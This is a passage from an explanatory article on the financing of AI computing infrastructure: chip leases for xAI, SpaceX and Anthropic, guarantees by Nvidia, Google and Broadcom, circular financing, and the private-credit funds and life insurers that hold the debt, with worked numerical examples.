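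The special-purpose vehicle owns the chips and owes the debt, and the xAI subsidiary owes the rent. SpaceX now guarantees the lease, which helped the notes get an investment-grade rating. xAI's secured notes from June 2025 had paid 12.5% interest.

If the tenant stops paying and SpaceX doesn't step in, Valor's investors take the first loss. Their stake is 35% of the purchase price, so the chips could lose about a third of their value before the lenders' $3.5 billion was at risk. The rent should reduce that debt over time.

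The accounting is much less favourable to SpaceX than Hyperion's is to Meta. If a company sells equipment and immediately rents it back under a finance lease, US rules don't treat the deal as a sale. The company must keep the equipment on its books and record the money it received as debt. A five-year lease on chips can easily count as a finance lease, because it may cover most of their useful life. SpaceX disclosed in its share prospectus that it had recorded about $4.5 billion of such debt after a sale and leaseback in November 2025. Cape Fear Advisors puts the debt from all the Valor leases at $12.9 billion.

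The total rent commitment is larger, with more than $20 billion of lease obligations to Valor, according to World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments*. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

SpaceX signed a far bigger lease on 1 December 2026. A company managed by an affiliate of Apollo will buy up to $51.3 billion of chips and related equipment and lease them to SpaceX in batches, each for about five years. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) takes the terms from SpaceX's filing. SpaceX pays 15% of the price before the lessor buys each batch. It then pays one-nineteenth of the remaining 85% each quarter, plus interest at about 8.28%. At the end of the lease, it can buy the chips for a nominal sum.

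The lessor legally owns the chips, but SpaceX bears nearly all the risk of a fall in their value. It has to pay for them in full however little they are worth, and it can't end the lease early without paying the outstanding balance and a further charge. Its option to buy the chips for a nominal price should also make this a finance lease, although SpaceX hasn't yet said how it will account for the deal.

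The 15% upfront payment is new. SpaceX's October commitment letter described twenty equal quarterly instalments plus interest, according to secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026). SpaceX would still have owed 60% of the purchase price after eight of those instalments. Under the signed lease, it will owe about 49% after the upfront payment and eight instalments, which gives the lessor a good deal more protection against falling chip prices.

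### The $35 billion deal for Anthropic

In June 2026 Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $35 billion to supply Anthropic with chips. Apollo (2026) calls it "the largest private financing ever executed". It is the first deal in a programme run by the chip company Broadcom. The money will be drawn over several years and will pay for more than one gigawatt of computing capacity. Capacity's *Inside the $35bn deal* (2026) reports that the chips are going to sites operated by Fluidstack, a neocloud.

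A special-purpose vehicle buys Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) chips and leases them to Anthropic. SentiSense's *Apollo and Blackstone Provide $35B Chip Financing for Anthropic AI Expansion*, a brief market summary, lists the debt as roughly $6 billion of senior A1 notes, $24 billion to $25 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of junior B notes.

Those three layers add up to the whole $35 billion. Unless there is also some equity or an outside guarantee, the B noteholders take the first loss. Suppose the vehicle had spent all the money on chips and Anthropic stopped paying a year later, before the vehicle had repaid any principal. If the chips had lost 35% of their value by then, they would sell for $22.75 billion. Paying the layers in order would give the A1 investors all their money, the A2 investors about 68% of theirs and the B investors nothing.

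The chips' loss in value matters less to the lenders while Anthropic keeps paying rent. In that case, who bears the loss depends on whether the rent repays the full cost of the chips and who gets them when the lease ends. Apollo's announcement doesn't cover either point.

| | Owns the chips | Pays for their use | Loses first if the payments stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's DDTL 4.0 | CoreWeave's subsidiary | reportedly Meta | CoreWeave, up to its stake in the deal |
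| Valor's $5.4bn vehicle | the vehicle | xAI, with a SpaceX guarantee | Valor's investors |
| SpaceX's December lease | Apollo-managed lessor | SpaceX | the lessor's investors |
| Anthropic's TPUs | the vehicle | Anthropic | apparently the B noteholders |

### When the chips are worth less than the loan

Suppose a company buys $1 billion of chips with an $800 million loan and repays $160 million of principal a year for five years. The table compares the remaining loan with the value of the chips if they lose 35% or 20% of their value each year.

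| End of year | Loan still owed | Chips, losing 35% a year | Surplus or shortfall | Chips, losing 20% a year | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $800m | $1,000m | +$200m | $1,000m | +$200m |
| 1 | $640m | $650m | +$10m | $800m | +$160m |
| 2 | $480m | $422m | −$58m | $640m | +$160m |
| 3 | $320m | $275m | −$45m | $512m | +$192m |
| 4 | $160m | $179m | +$19m | $410m | +$250m |
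| 5 | nothing | $116m | +$116m | $328m | +$328m |

At the faster rate, the lender could lose money if the customer stopped paying in the middle of the loan. After two years, selling the chips for $422 million would leave the lender $58 million short, and a hurried sale of so many chips would probably fetch less. The lender gets all its money back only if the customer's contract continues or someone else rents the chips.

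If the chips lose 20% of their value a year, they are always worth more than the loan. The loan exceeds their value at some point only if they lose more than about 31% a year. That threshold drops to about 26% if the loan covers 90% of the cost, the maximum on DDTL 4.0.

The contract must also cover interest. At 7%, the company owes the lender $216 million in the first year and $194 million in the third. If the customer pays $250 million a year after running costs and leaves at the end of year two, a replacement customer could pay 22% less and still cover the third year's payment. The lender would do much better to keep the chips running for that customer than to sell them at a loss.

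Repaying a loan is harder if the original customer contract is due to end before the loan does. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*, describes this gap in CoreWeave's DDTL 5.5 loan. In its example, the borrower would owe $182 million in the fourth year, so a new customer would have to pay at least 73% of the original net price to cover this. The price could therefore fall by no more than about 10% a year.

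Real three-year contracts should be safer than that, because customers pay more for short contracts, which lets the borrower repay faster. Moody's and Fitch also rated CoreWeave's loan only one or two notches below investment grade. But these lenders are relying on what three-year-old chips can earn, whereas the lenders on DDTL 4.0 are relying mostly on Meta.

### How long chips keep earning

The dispute over how long AI chips last began as an argument about profits. A company that spreads the cost of $1 billion of chips evenly over six years reports an expense of $167 million a year, compared with $333 million a year over three years. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the big cloud companies of overstating how long their chips would last. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion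 between 2026 and 2028.

Companies assume different useful lives for their servers. In early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its figure to five and a half. CoreWeave assumes six years.

Burry's argument depends on how quickly better chips arrive. A newer chip can do more work with the same electricity, so a data centre that can't get more power has a reason to replace chips that still work.

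Others argue that older chips can still answer users' questions, even if a laboratory may want the newest ones to train its next model. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November 2025 that the company had renewed a large contract for H100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2022, at within 5% of the original price. He also said its A100s, launched in 2020, were fully booked. These claims are hard to reconcile with a useful life of two or three years, although Intrator has an obvious interest in showing that chips last longer.

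In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II. Colossus opened in 2024, so some of its chips were nearly two years old and still in demand from a leading laboratory. SpaceX doesn't give a separate price for the older site, so the contract doesn't show how much value those chips have lost.

Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). GKToday's *SpaceX Signs Computing-Power Agreement With Google* puts the capacity at about 110,000 Nvidia chips plus supporting equipment. That is roughly $8,400 a month per chip, or $11.50 an hour, including power and the building.

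CoreWeave's prices are also high, but the gap between its short and long contracts suggests that prices are expected to fall. In November 2026 it was charging more than $40 million a year per megawatt on short contracts and $20 million to $25 million on contracts of four or five years. If the short contracts last one year and start at $40 million, their price would have to fall by about 29% a year over five years, or 38% a year over four, for a series of them to cost the same as a long contract at $22.5 million a year.

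This is only a rough guide to what buyers expect. Some of the extra price pays for flexibility, and CoreWeave will accept less on a long contract because it can borrow against the contract, so buyers probably expect a smaller decline. Even so, a 35% annual fall in value doesn't look absurd while chips are scarce and expensive.

Resale prices would be better evidence of the chips' value than rents, but there has been no large forced sale of recent AI chips. Some lenders use the chips' depreciated cost instead. DDTL 2.0 can require faster repayment to keep the loan below a set share of that cost. In the example, chips written down evenly over six years would still be worth $667 million on paper after two years, and the $480 million loan would look safe at 72% of that value. If the chips could be sold for only $422 million, the loan would be 114% of their value.

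Customers have kept renting old chips, which so far supports the companies' position on how long chips can earn money, but almost all of this evidence comes from a period of shortage. A slump in demand would push down rents and resale prices just as customers were looking for a way out of their contracts, and some could leave quickly. Either side can end Anthropic's contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, and the same will be true of Google's after 31 December 2026. Second Order by TKN estimates that, at full scale, SpaceX's new chip lease will cost it about $3.2 billion a quarter for nearly five years, whether or not those customers stay.

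## Guarantees and purchase commitments from cloud companies and chip makers

A lender to a young AI company wants to know who will pay if that company can't. When lenders financed xAI's chips, SpaceX guaranteed its subsidiary's lease. In other deals the guarantor is an outside company, often a supplier such as Google or Nvidia.

Suppose a developer owns a finished campus that earns $100 million a year in net rent from a neocloud, and lenders want that rent to be at least 1.3 times the annual interest. If they charge 10% because they doubt the neocloud will survive, the developer can borrow about $770 million. If a hyperscaler guarantees the rent and the rate drops to 7%, the developer can borrow $1.1 billion without the hyperscaler having borrowed or spent anything.

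### Guaranteeing another firm's rent

Bitcoin miners, which run warehouses of computers to earn the cryptocurrency, often have the large power connections that AI companies need. In 2025 two of them, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, agreed to house AI computers for the neocloud Fluidstack. Lenders had little reason to trust a start-up's promise to pay rent for ten years or more, so Google agreed to cover part of it if Fluidstack didn't pay.

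| Site owner | Contracted revenue from Fluidstack | Google's guarantee | Years of average revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher Mining | $3bn over 10 years | $1.4bn | 4.7 |
| TeraWulf | $6.7bn over 10 years | $3.2bn | 4.8 |
| TeraWulf's joint venture with Fluidstack | $9.5bn over 25 years | $1.3bn | 3.4 |

The Cipher figures come from Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $3 Billion in Contracted Revenue* (2025), and the TeraWulf figures come from Paul, Weiss. Both law firms worked on the deals, and both describe the guarantees as support for the projects' debt. Lenders can accept less than five years of guaranteed revenue if it is enough to repay most of what they are owed.

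Google received 5.4% of Cipher's shares, according to Fortune (2025), and rights to buy about 14% of TeraWulf. It also has a commercial interest in Fluidstack's growth, because Fluidstack is due to operate sites for the Google-designed chips that Anthropic leases. Google gains if the two landlords grow and owes the rent only if Fluidstack fails, but in that case its stakes in the landlords will probably have lost value too.

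A guarantor may record a small liability for such a promise, but it discloses the maximum payment in the notes to its accounts. In its report for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia put its maximum exposure at $3.5 billion for guarantees of neoclouds' leases. Nvidia had also signed about $20 billion of data-centre leases itself. These start in its fiscal years 2028 and 2029, and Nvidia expects to pass them on to other companies before then. If it can't, it will be the tenant.

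### The $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI

By far the largest of these guarantees is for PORTS-Pike, a campus in Ohio. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee the leases on the first 4.25 gigawatts, up to $105 billion. The guarantee covers the cost of the land, power and buildings, but not the chips.

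If OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying, SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same price and, if that fails, for a buyer (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). Nvidia's guarantee then covers the shortfall, as Meta's does at Hyperion. Here, the shortfall is roughly the gap between a guaranteed minimum value for the lease and the proceeds of the new lease or sale.

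The campus has nine phases, so the cap averages nearly $12 billion a phase. Suppose OpenAI defaults on a phase with a guaranteed minimum of $12 billion. If AI companies are still short of space and a new lease brings in $9 billion, Nvidia pays $3 billion. If demand has collapsed and SB Energy recovers only $2 billion, Nvidia pays $10 billion. OpenAI has to reimburse Nvidia, but may not be able to if it is insolvent.

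Dina interprets Nvidia's guarantee as covering the buildings' value, not OpenAI's rent. Nvidia makes that distinction less clear by describing its support as limited to "defined portions of lease and power payments" plus a residual-value commitment. Under either reading, Nvidia pays only after OpenAI has failed to pay.

Each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease starts, from 2028 onwards, and shrinks as OpenAI pays rent. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said in November that projects get no support if they stall before their financing, land, power and computing equipment are in place, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). A construction lender could therefore be left with an unfinished building and no claim on Nvidia. The guarantee helps that lender mainly by making the loan easier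 to refinance once the building opens.

The guarantee also ends if OpenAI achieves "a satisfactory credit rating", according to the Nvidia filing quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026). It therefore supports OpenAI until the company can borrow on its own credit, but lenders would then be exposed to any later fall in that credit.

In return, PORTS-Pike will use Nvidia equipment almost exclusively. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that each generation of chips installed there could bring the company $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. At Nvidia's latest net profit margin of 56%, one generation would earn $84 billion to $112 billion, about the maximum cost of the guarantee. Not all of that profit is a gain from the deal, because Nvidia could probably sell many of the chips to other buyers while supply is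 scarce.

Investors were uneasy about the size of the guarantee. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during one day in July, when reports put it at up to $250 billion, according to Fortune (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia's maximum exposure on all its guarantees had reached $118 billion by that date, although it had paid nothing so far. PORTS-Pike accounted for $105 billion of this exposure. Guarantees for other companies made up the remaining $13 billion or so, up from $3.5 billion three months earlier.

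### Promising to buy unsold capacity

In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy any data-centre capacity that CoreWeave can't sell through early 2032, in a deal worth $6.3 billion. Nvidia has to pay for unsold capacity even if no one has defaulted. This gives CoreWeave a minimum income from that capacity, which its lenders can count on when they decide how much to lend.

Nvidia has since made similar agreements with other neoclouds. The neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia commits to renting computing power from it. If another customer offers more, the neocloud can sell the computing power to that customer instead. Nvidia's commitment then shrinks, and Nvidia may receive a share of the revenue.

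Suppose Nvidia has agreed to pay $100 million a year for a block of capacity. If the market price is $130 million, the neocloud sells to someone else. If it is $60 million, Nvidia pays $100 million for computing power worth $60 million, which it can use for its own research, so its real loss is $40 million. But Nvidia's researchers can use only a limited amount of computing power, and in a slump many neoclouds would want to sell to Nvidia at once.

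Nvidia reported $36 billion of these commitments in July 2026. The notes to its accounts list them in a table of future obligations, separately from the guarantees, so the $118 billion does not include them.

### Guaranteeing what chips will be worth

Hepp's article for Chicago Booth reports that Broadcom has guaranteed the $35 billion of debt behind Anthropic's leased chips. Broadcom, which makes the chips, has promised to cover the shortfall if Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for less than the debt. Hepp describes the senior notes as a claim on Broadcom's promise and the junior notes as a claim on the chips, so the promise seems to protect only the senior lenders.

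In the earlier example, Anthropic defaulted after a year and the chips sold for $22.75 billion, but the senior lenders were owed about $30.5 billion. Under Broadcom's guarantee, Broadcom would pay the $7.75 billion they would otherwise have lost. The junior lenders would still lose everything.

Nvidia may offer something similar through its $500 billion financing plan. It signed memorandums with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR, which aim to raise the money from outside investors. Nvidia (2026) said in August that the partnerships still depended on final agreements. In its explanation of the plan, Nvidia wrote that it may in some cases provide "a residual-value support mechanism for up to 25% of an opportunity".

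The value of that offer depends on what the 25% means. In the earlier example of $1 billion of chips with an $800 million loan, the borrower owes $480 million after two years and the chips are worth $422 million. If Nvidia absorbs the first $250 million of a lender's losses, it covers the whole $58 million shortfall. If it promises only that the chips will be worth at least 25% of their original price, it pays nothing, because they are still worth 42%. *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the details of each arrangement were still unknown.

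Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, described Nvidia's support as "in a certain sense, a price cut". If it lowered the interest rate on that $800 million loan by two percentage points, the borrower would save about $48 million over five years, equivalent to a discount of nearly 5% on the chips. Unlike a discount, the support costs Nvidia cash only if the chips lose too much value.

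Outsiders find it hard to add up these promises. Hepp considers supplier financing and guarantees among the least transparent parts of the market and doesn't estimate a total. The BIS has complained that the terms of deals between AI companies and their suppliers are "typically poorly disclosed", with a risk that borrowers pledge the same asset more than once, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). Nvidia was much more open about PORTS-Pike, publishing the guarantee's cap, trigger and termination conditions on the day it announced the deal.

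### Take-or-pay contracts

A strong company can also support a weaker one just by being its customer. Meta's take-or-pay contract supports CoreWeave's chip loans in this way, although Meta owes the lenders nothing. Meta has to start paying once CoreWeave delivers the capacity.

The supplier counts the contract in its backlog of future sales, while the customer usually discloses it as a purchase commitment in the notes to its accounts and doesn't record it as debt.

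Hepp warns that even a ten-year contract gives little protection if the customer can cancel after 90 days. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is for $15 billion a year but has such a clause, so Anthropic is firmly committed to less than $4 billion at any time.

### Circular financing

Critics call an arrangement circular when a supplier invests in, lends to or otherwise supports its own customer. In the simplest case, a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, but no money has come in from outside the two companies. The investment pays off only if the laboratory later earns enough from its own customers.

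*Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026, BIS Bulletin 137) is the most systematic attempt to measure this. The researchers started with 1,246 AI firms, from chip makers to companies that sell AI applications. They took investment deals from the PitchBook database and supplier-customer links from FactSet, then checked for missing relationships by hand. They found 972 pairs in which one firm had invested in the other between 2021 and 2025. They count an investment as circular if the two firms also traded with each other at any time in those five years.

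By this definition, 16.1% of the investment deals between AI firms were circular, but those deals accounted for 46.4% of the money. The average circular deal was therefore about 4.5 times as large as the average deal without a trading relationship. In 64% of circular relationships, the investor was the supplier. In others, the customer invested in its supplier, or the two firms sold things to each other.

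The 46.4% figure includes the full value of a funding round even if only one AI firm in it also trades with the recipient, so it doesn't show how much of the investment came back to the investors as sales. If a laboratory raises $10 billion from 20 investors, and one of them is an AI firm that contributes $500 million and also sells it chips, the whole $10 billion counts as circular. The trade may also be small, or have started years after the investment. On the other hand, the study covers equity and debt deals, so a guarantee like the one for PORTS-Pike wouldn't count by itself, and the data stop before the large commitments of 2026.

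Nvidia rejects the label for PORTS-Pike because "OpenAI will pay the lease". This fairly answers the charge that Nvidia is simply paying for its own sales. But the guarantee makes it easier for SB Energy to borrow for a campus that will use Nvidia's chips, so some of Nvidia's future sales depend on its own credit.

Nvidia makes a similar defence of the $500 billion plan, in which outside investors are supposed to put up most of the money and judge each project for themselves. Roytburg reports that Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, told clients this eased worries about circular financing. This arrangement reduces Nvidia's share of the risk, but the outside investors still depend on demand for AI, and they may judge a project less strictly if Nvidia will cover part of any loss.

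Suppliers also have ordinary business reasons to finance their customers. Frost and colleagues point out that a supplier can see how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the customer is growing, which an outside lender may find hard to judge. Nvidia says it is securing land, power and buildings as it would any other scarce input, because they now limit how many chips its customers can install.

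### When the guarantor is in trouble too

A guarantee is most useful when the guarantor's fortunes have little to do with the borrower's. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a tenant fails and a 5% chance that its guarantor does. The lender loses both sources of payment with this probability:

P(both fail) = P(tenant fails) × P(guarantor fails, given that the tenant has failed)

If a tenant has a 10% chance of defaulting and its guarantor has a 5% chance, the chance that both default is 10% × 5%, or 0.5%, as long as the two risks are unrelated. But if the guarantor would default only in an AI slump that also brings down the tenant, the chance is 5%, ten times as high.

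The numbers in this example are invented, and Nvidia is far less likely to fail, but its guarantee for OpenAI has the same weakness. If OpenAI defaulted because demand for AI had collapsed, Nvidia would lose a huge customer and its other sales would probably fall. Its payment under the guarantee would be large because SB Energy would have trouble finding a new tenant. Nvidia might also have to buy idle capacity from neoclouds while honouring its commitments to its own suppliers. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts those supplier commitments at $390 billion. Broadcom has a similar problem, since a slump that made it pay for Anthropic's chips would also hurt its chip sales. Hepp compares it to the bond insurers that guaranteed complex debt before the 2008 crisis.

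Telecom equipment makers got into trouble around 2000 by lending to their customers. Lucent, then the largest in the US, lent to young phone and internet companies so that they could buy its equipment. Its lending commitments reached about $8 billion, roughly a quarter of its yearly revenue. Many of these customers had few subscribers and constantly needed new funding. When investors stopped funding them, Lucent lost sales and loan repayments at the same time. One customer, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Lucent's revenue fell by more than half between fiscal 2000 and fiscal 2002.

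Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees also equals about a quarter of its yearly revenue, at the latest quarter's pace. But Nvidia is far more profitable than Lucent was. It earned $64.9 billion in that quarter, so its maximum exposure is less than two quarters' profit. Lucent had actually lent money, whereas most of Nvidia's guarantees haven't yet taken effect.

If a harsh slump cut Nvidia's profit by 80%, to about $52 billion a year, paying half of the PORTS-Pike cap would use up a whole year's profit. Nvidia could probably survive that, and its guarantee would still be worth a lot to lenders.

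AI companies are also short of computing power, whereas the telecom companies built far more fibre than they could use at the time. Nvidia reports that the price of renting an H100 chip for a year rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Nvidia has an interest in choosing favourable figures, but rising rents for an old chip are hard to explain without strong demand.

They are weaker evidence of demand in 2030, when most of PORTS-Pike should be open. Some of today's demand comes from AI laboratories that pay with investors' money, which could run short as it did for Lucent's customers. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) adds that the new financing deals assume no laboratory will find a way to do the same work with far fewer chips.

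Kress expects the leading AI laboratories to provide about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2026, EconoTimes reports. Nvidia also depends on them indirectly, because hyperscalers buy more than half of its data-centre products and rent some of that computing power to the same laboratories. But hyperscalers have large older businesses, which few of Lucent's riskier customers had.

Nvidia could also stop offering support before it has to pay anything. Kress told analysts in November that Nvidia was considering carefully which companies it wanted to help finance. Giving less support would limit Nvidia's losses in a slump, but a neocloud that needs a new guarantee to refinance its debt could fail without one, as Winstar did when Lucent stopped lending to it.

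## Who holds the debt

When a tenant stops paying and no guarantor covers the shortfall, the owners of the vehicle's debt take the loss. At Hyperion, the bond manager PIMCO reportedly bought about $18 billion of the $27.3 billion of notes. PIMCO invests for clients, including pension funds, insurers and investors in its mutual funds. If the notes lost a tenth of their value, those clients would lose about $1.8 billion, and PIMCO would lose some fees.

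Most data-centre debt is hard to trace to its holders. BIS reports that private credit funds and other institutional investors hold the debt of special-purpose vehicles, but gives no breakdown. Axios' *How growing credit risk could pop the AI bubble* points out that it can be unclear whether the technology company, the lender or the investors in a loan fund would bear a loss.

### Who can ask for their money back

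How a debt holder behaves in a slump depends a lot on whether its own investors can withdraw their money. These are the usual withdrawal terms, though they vary by fund.

| Holder | Whose money is at stake | Its own borrowing | Can investors withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-end private credit fund | mostly institutions | often, from banks | not for several years |
| Private credit fund for individuals | savers | often about $1 for each $1 they invest | usually up to 5% of the fund each quarter |
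| Bond mutual fund | savers and institutions | usually little | daily |
| Life insurer | policyholders and the insurer's owners | its main debts are its policies | often, with a penalty |
| Pension fund | workers, pensioners and employers | usually little | mostly not |

Pension funds and closed-end funds can wait out a fall in prices because nobody can force them to sell. A closed-end fund still loses money if borrowers fail to pay, and its own borrowing magnifies the loss. Suppose investors put $1 billion into a fund, which borrows another $1 billion at 6.5% and lends the $2 billion at 10%. After interest but before fees, it earns $135 million a year, a return of 13.5% instead of the 10% it would earn without borrowing. If it loses 10% of what it has lent, its investors lose 20% of their money.

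A mutual fund has to repay departing investors within days, so it could have to sell Hyperion notes at a bad time, though it would normally sell government bonds first.

Funds for individuals fall in between because they allow limited withdrawals. If a $10 billion fund pays out at most 5% a quarter and investors ask to withdraw $2 billion, each gets a quarter of their request and must wait for the rest. The limit keeps the fund from having to sell loans in a hurry, but fear of being made to wait can also lead investors to withdraw early. In November 2025 Blue Owl, the majority owner of Hyperion, dropped a plan to merge one of its private funds into a listed one. It had paused withdrawals from the private fund for the merger. The listed fund's shares were trading about 20% below the stated value of its assets, so the merger would have given the private fund's investors a large loss on paper.

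That fund lent to ordinary companies. BIS's *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* likewise links the pressure for withdrawals to private credit's push to attract individual investors, at a time when investors feared that AI would ruin some software borrowers. After October 2025, listed lending funds with a lot of software loans did about 5 percentage points worse than those with few.

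So these withdrawals did not reflect investors' views on data centres. A fund that lends to both software companies and data centres is partly hedged, because its software loans lose value if AI does very well and its data-centre loans lose value if AI disappoints. But a fund that is repaying investors has less to lend, including to data-centre developers that need to refinance.

### AI's share of private credit

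Aldasoro and colleagues found in a January 2026 BIS bulletin that private credit funds had more than $200 billion of outstanding loans to AI firms. These loans made up almost 8% of the funds' lending, up from less than 1%. Universal Asset Owners reports the finding as 8% of all private credit.

The 8% is a poor measure of data-centre debt. Aldasoro and colleagues counted a borrower as an AI firm if the PitchBook database listed it under "Artificial Intelligence", "Big Data" or "Cloud Tech". This method could include a cloud software company with little AI business, and it might miss a vehicle that owns a data-centre campus. The average AI loan was $169 million, while Hyperion's notes total about 160 times that. The figure also covers only loans by funds, so it excludes debt that insurers and bond managers buy directly.

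AI firms received about 4% of direct loans in 2025, which seems too low to match an 8% share of the total. The 4% probably counts loans rather than dollars. AI loans were nearly twice as large as the average loan to other sectors, so 4% of the loans would be about 7% of the money.

Only about a fifth of funds lend to AI firms. Aldasoro and colleagues describe the average fund's exposure as modest, at about 5% of its lending. If that average includes the funds with no AI loans, the funds that do lend to AI firms have on average about a quarter of their lending in AI, which is a lot for one industry.

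The bulletin projects that private credit to AI firms will reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030, based on forecasts that AI investment will grow by 50% to 300%. (A literal 300% increase would raise $200 billion to $800 billion, not $600 billion.) Those forecasts already look low, because they put the rise in yearly US data-centre spending at $100 billion to $225 billion over five years, while the five hyperscalers' worldwide capital spending is on course to rise by about $360 billion in 2026 alone.

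Hepp's later figure for private credit is also about $200 billion, but it is his own estimate, so it doesn't show whether the total has grown since January. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), another BIS bulletin, finds that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements are funding a rising share of AI investment, so the total has probably grown.

### Why life insurers want it

Life insurers sell annuities, which give buyers a fixed return for some years or an income for life in exchange for their savings. The insurer profits if it earns more on those savings than it promised to pay. *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators* (Rosanes, 2026) connects strong annuity sales to a search for higher yields, and puts insurers' holdings of private, hard-to-sell bonds at $807 billion in 2025.

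Suppose an insurer has promised 5% a year on $1 billion of annuities. Investing that money in Meta's own 20-year bonds, which paid 5.5% when sold in October 2025, would leave the insurer $5 million a year. Hyperion's notes from the same month paid 6.58% and would leave it $15.8 million a year. The insurer can also hold debt that is hard to sell, because annuity buyers who withdraw early usually pay a penalty.

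Estimates of life insurers' private lending vary with the definition. Meisenzahl, Overpeck and Polacek (2025), in *Life Insurers' Private Credit Investments and Annuity Market Share Capture*, put the total at $849 billion in 2024, or 14% of the insurers' balance sheets. Rodriguez (2026), in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*, uses a total of $1.2 trillion.

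The broadest count uses S&P data reported in *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook* (Rosanes, 2026). Life insurers held nearly $4 trillion of bonds at the end of 2025. Privately placed bonds made up 48.4% of that, or about $1.9 trillion, up from 37.4% five years earlier. The count presumably includes notes that large institutions can trade among themselves, such as QTS's Fayetteville bonds. None of these totals separates data centres from other borrowers.

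Meisenzahl and colleagues find that insurers owned by private-equity firms are driving the growth, much of which is in privately placed asset-backed securities and loans to other financial companies. Apollo, which led the lending for xAI's and Anthropic's chips, owns the annuity seller Athene, and KKR owns Global Atlantic. A group like this can earn fees for arranging a loan and for managing the insurer's money, plus the insurer's profit.

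One concern is that Apollo will give its insurer, Athene, the loans nobody else wants. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) makes this charge forcefully. One objection is that Apollo would hurt itself by filling Athene with bad loans, because its own capital in the insurer takes the first loss. But the fees arrive immediately and the losses may take years, which weakens the objection.

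Dayen also expects the public to share the cost if such an insurer fails, because state guaranty funds would pay its policyholders. These funds collect the money from other insurers, which can often deduct part of it later from their state taxes. The funds also cap payments, commonly at $250,000 per annuity owner, so people with larger annuities could still lose money.

Reinsurance can add another company between the policyholder and the debt. Berry (2026), in *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?*, reports that life insurers have moved long-term obligations to offshore reinsurers and to captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their own group. For example, an insurer in Iowa can pay a reinsurer in Bermuda, sometimes one in the same group, to take on part of its annuity obligations. The Iowa insurer still owes the policyholder, so it must cover the shortfall if the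 reinsurer can't pay. Its state regulator may know little about what the reinsurer owns.

### What a rating is worth

US regulators require an insurer to hold capital, its owners' money, against possible losses on each investment, in an amount that depends on the investment's rating. The figures below are the basic minimum for a life insurer, before adjustments for tax and for how diversified its investments are.

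| Investment of $1 billion | Rating | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own bonds | AA- | $5.2m |
| Hyperion notes | A+ | $6.6m |
| QTS's Fayetteville bonds | BBB (Moody's Baa2) | $15.2m |
| A bond two notches below investment grade | BB | $45.4m |
| A stake in a fund | none | about $300m |

For each $1 billion invested, the Hyperion notes pay an insurer $10.8 million a year more than Meta's bonds and require it to hold only about $1.3 million more capital. Even an insurer that holds several times the minimum capital will find that attractive.

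The low capital charge depends on Meta's promises. S&P considered the project fairly risky on its own. If it had rated the notes BB without Meta's support, an insurer would have had to hold about seven times as much capital against them. The guarantee therefore lowers Meta's borrowing cost partly by reducing the capital that regulators require lenders to hold.

It also ties the lenders more closely to Meta. An insurer might own Hyperion notes, El Paso notes, a CoreWeave chip loan and Meta's ordinary bonds. These have four different borrowers and several ratings, but they all depend on Meta. Eren's bulletin finds that off-balance-sheet AI debt concentrates risk on a few hyperscalers in this way, according to Universal Asset Owners' summary.

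A borrower normally chooses and pays the agencies that rate its debt, so it can approach several and hire the most generous. El Paso's notes, for example, had A+ from S&P and AA- from both Fitch and KBRA. An insurer must use the lower rating if there are two, and the second-lowest if there are three or more. For El Paso that is AA-, so hiring two extra agencies lowered the insurer's capital charge to that of Meta's own bonds.

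S&P published its reasons for the Hyperion rating, but many other borrowers get a private rating, which the rating agency shows only to the borrower and its investors. *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the ratings on insurers' data-centre projects are mostly private, and that many projects had investment-grade ratings while still under construction. Insurers must file these ratings with their regulators, but other investors and analysts can't check them.

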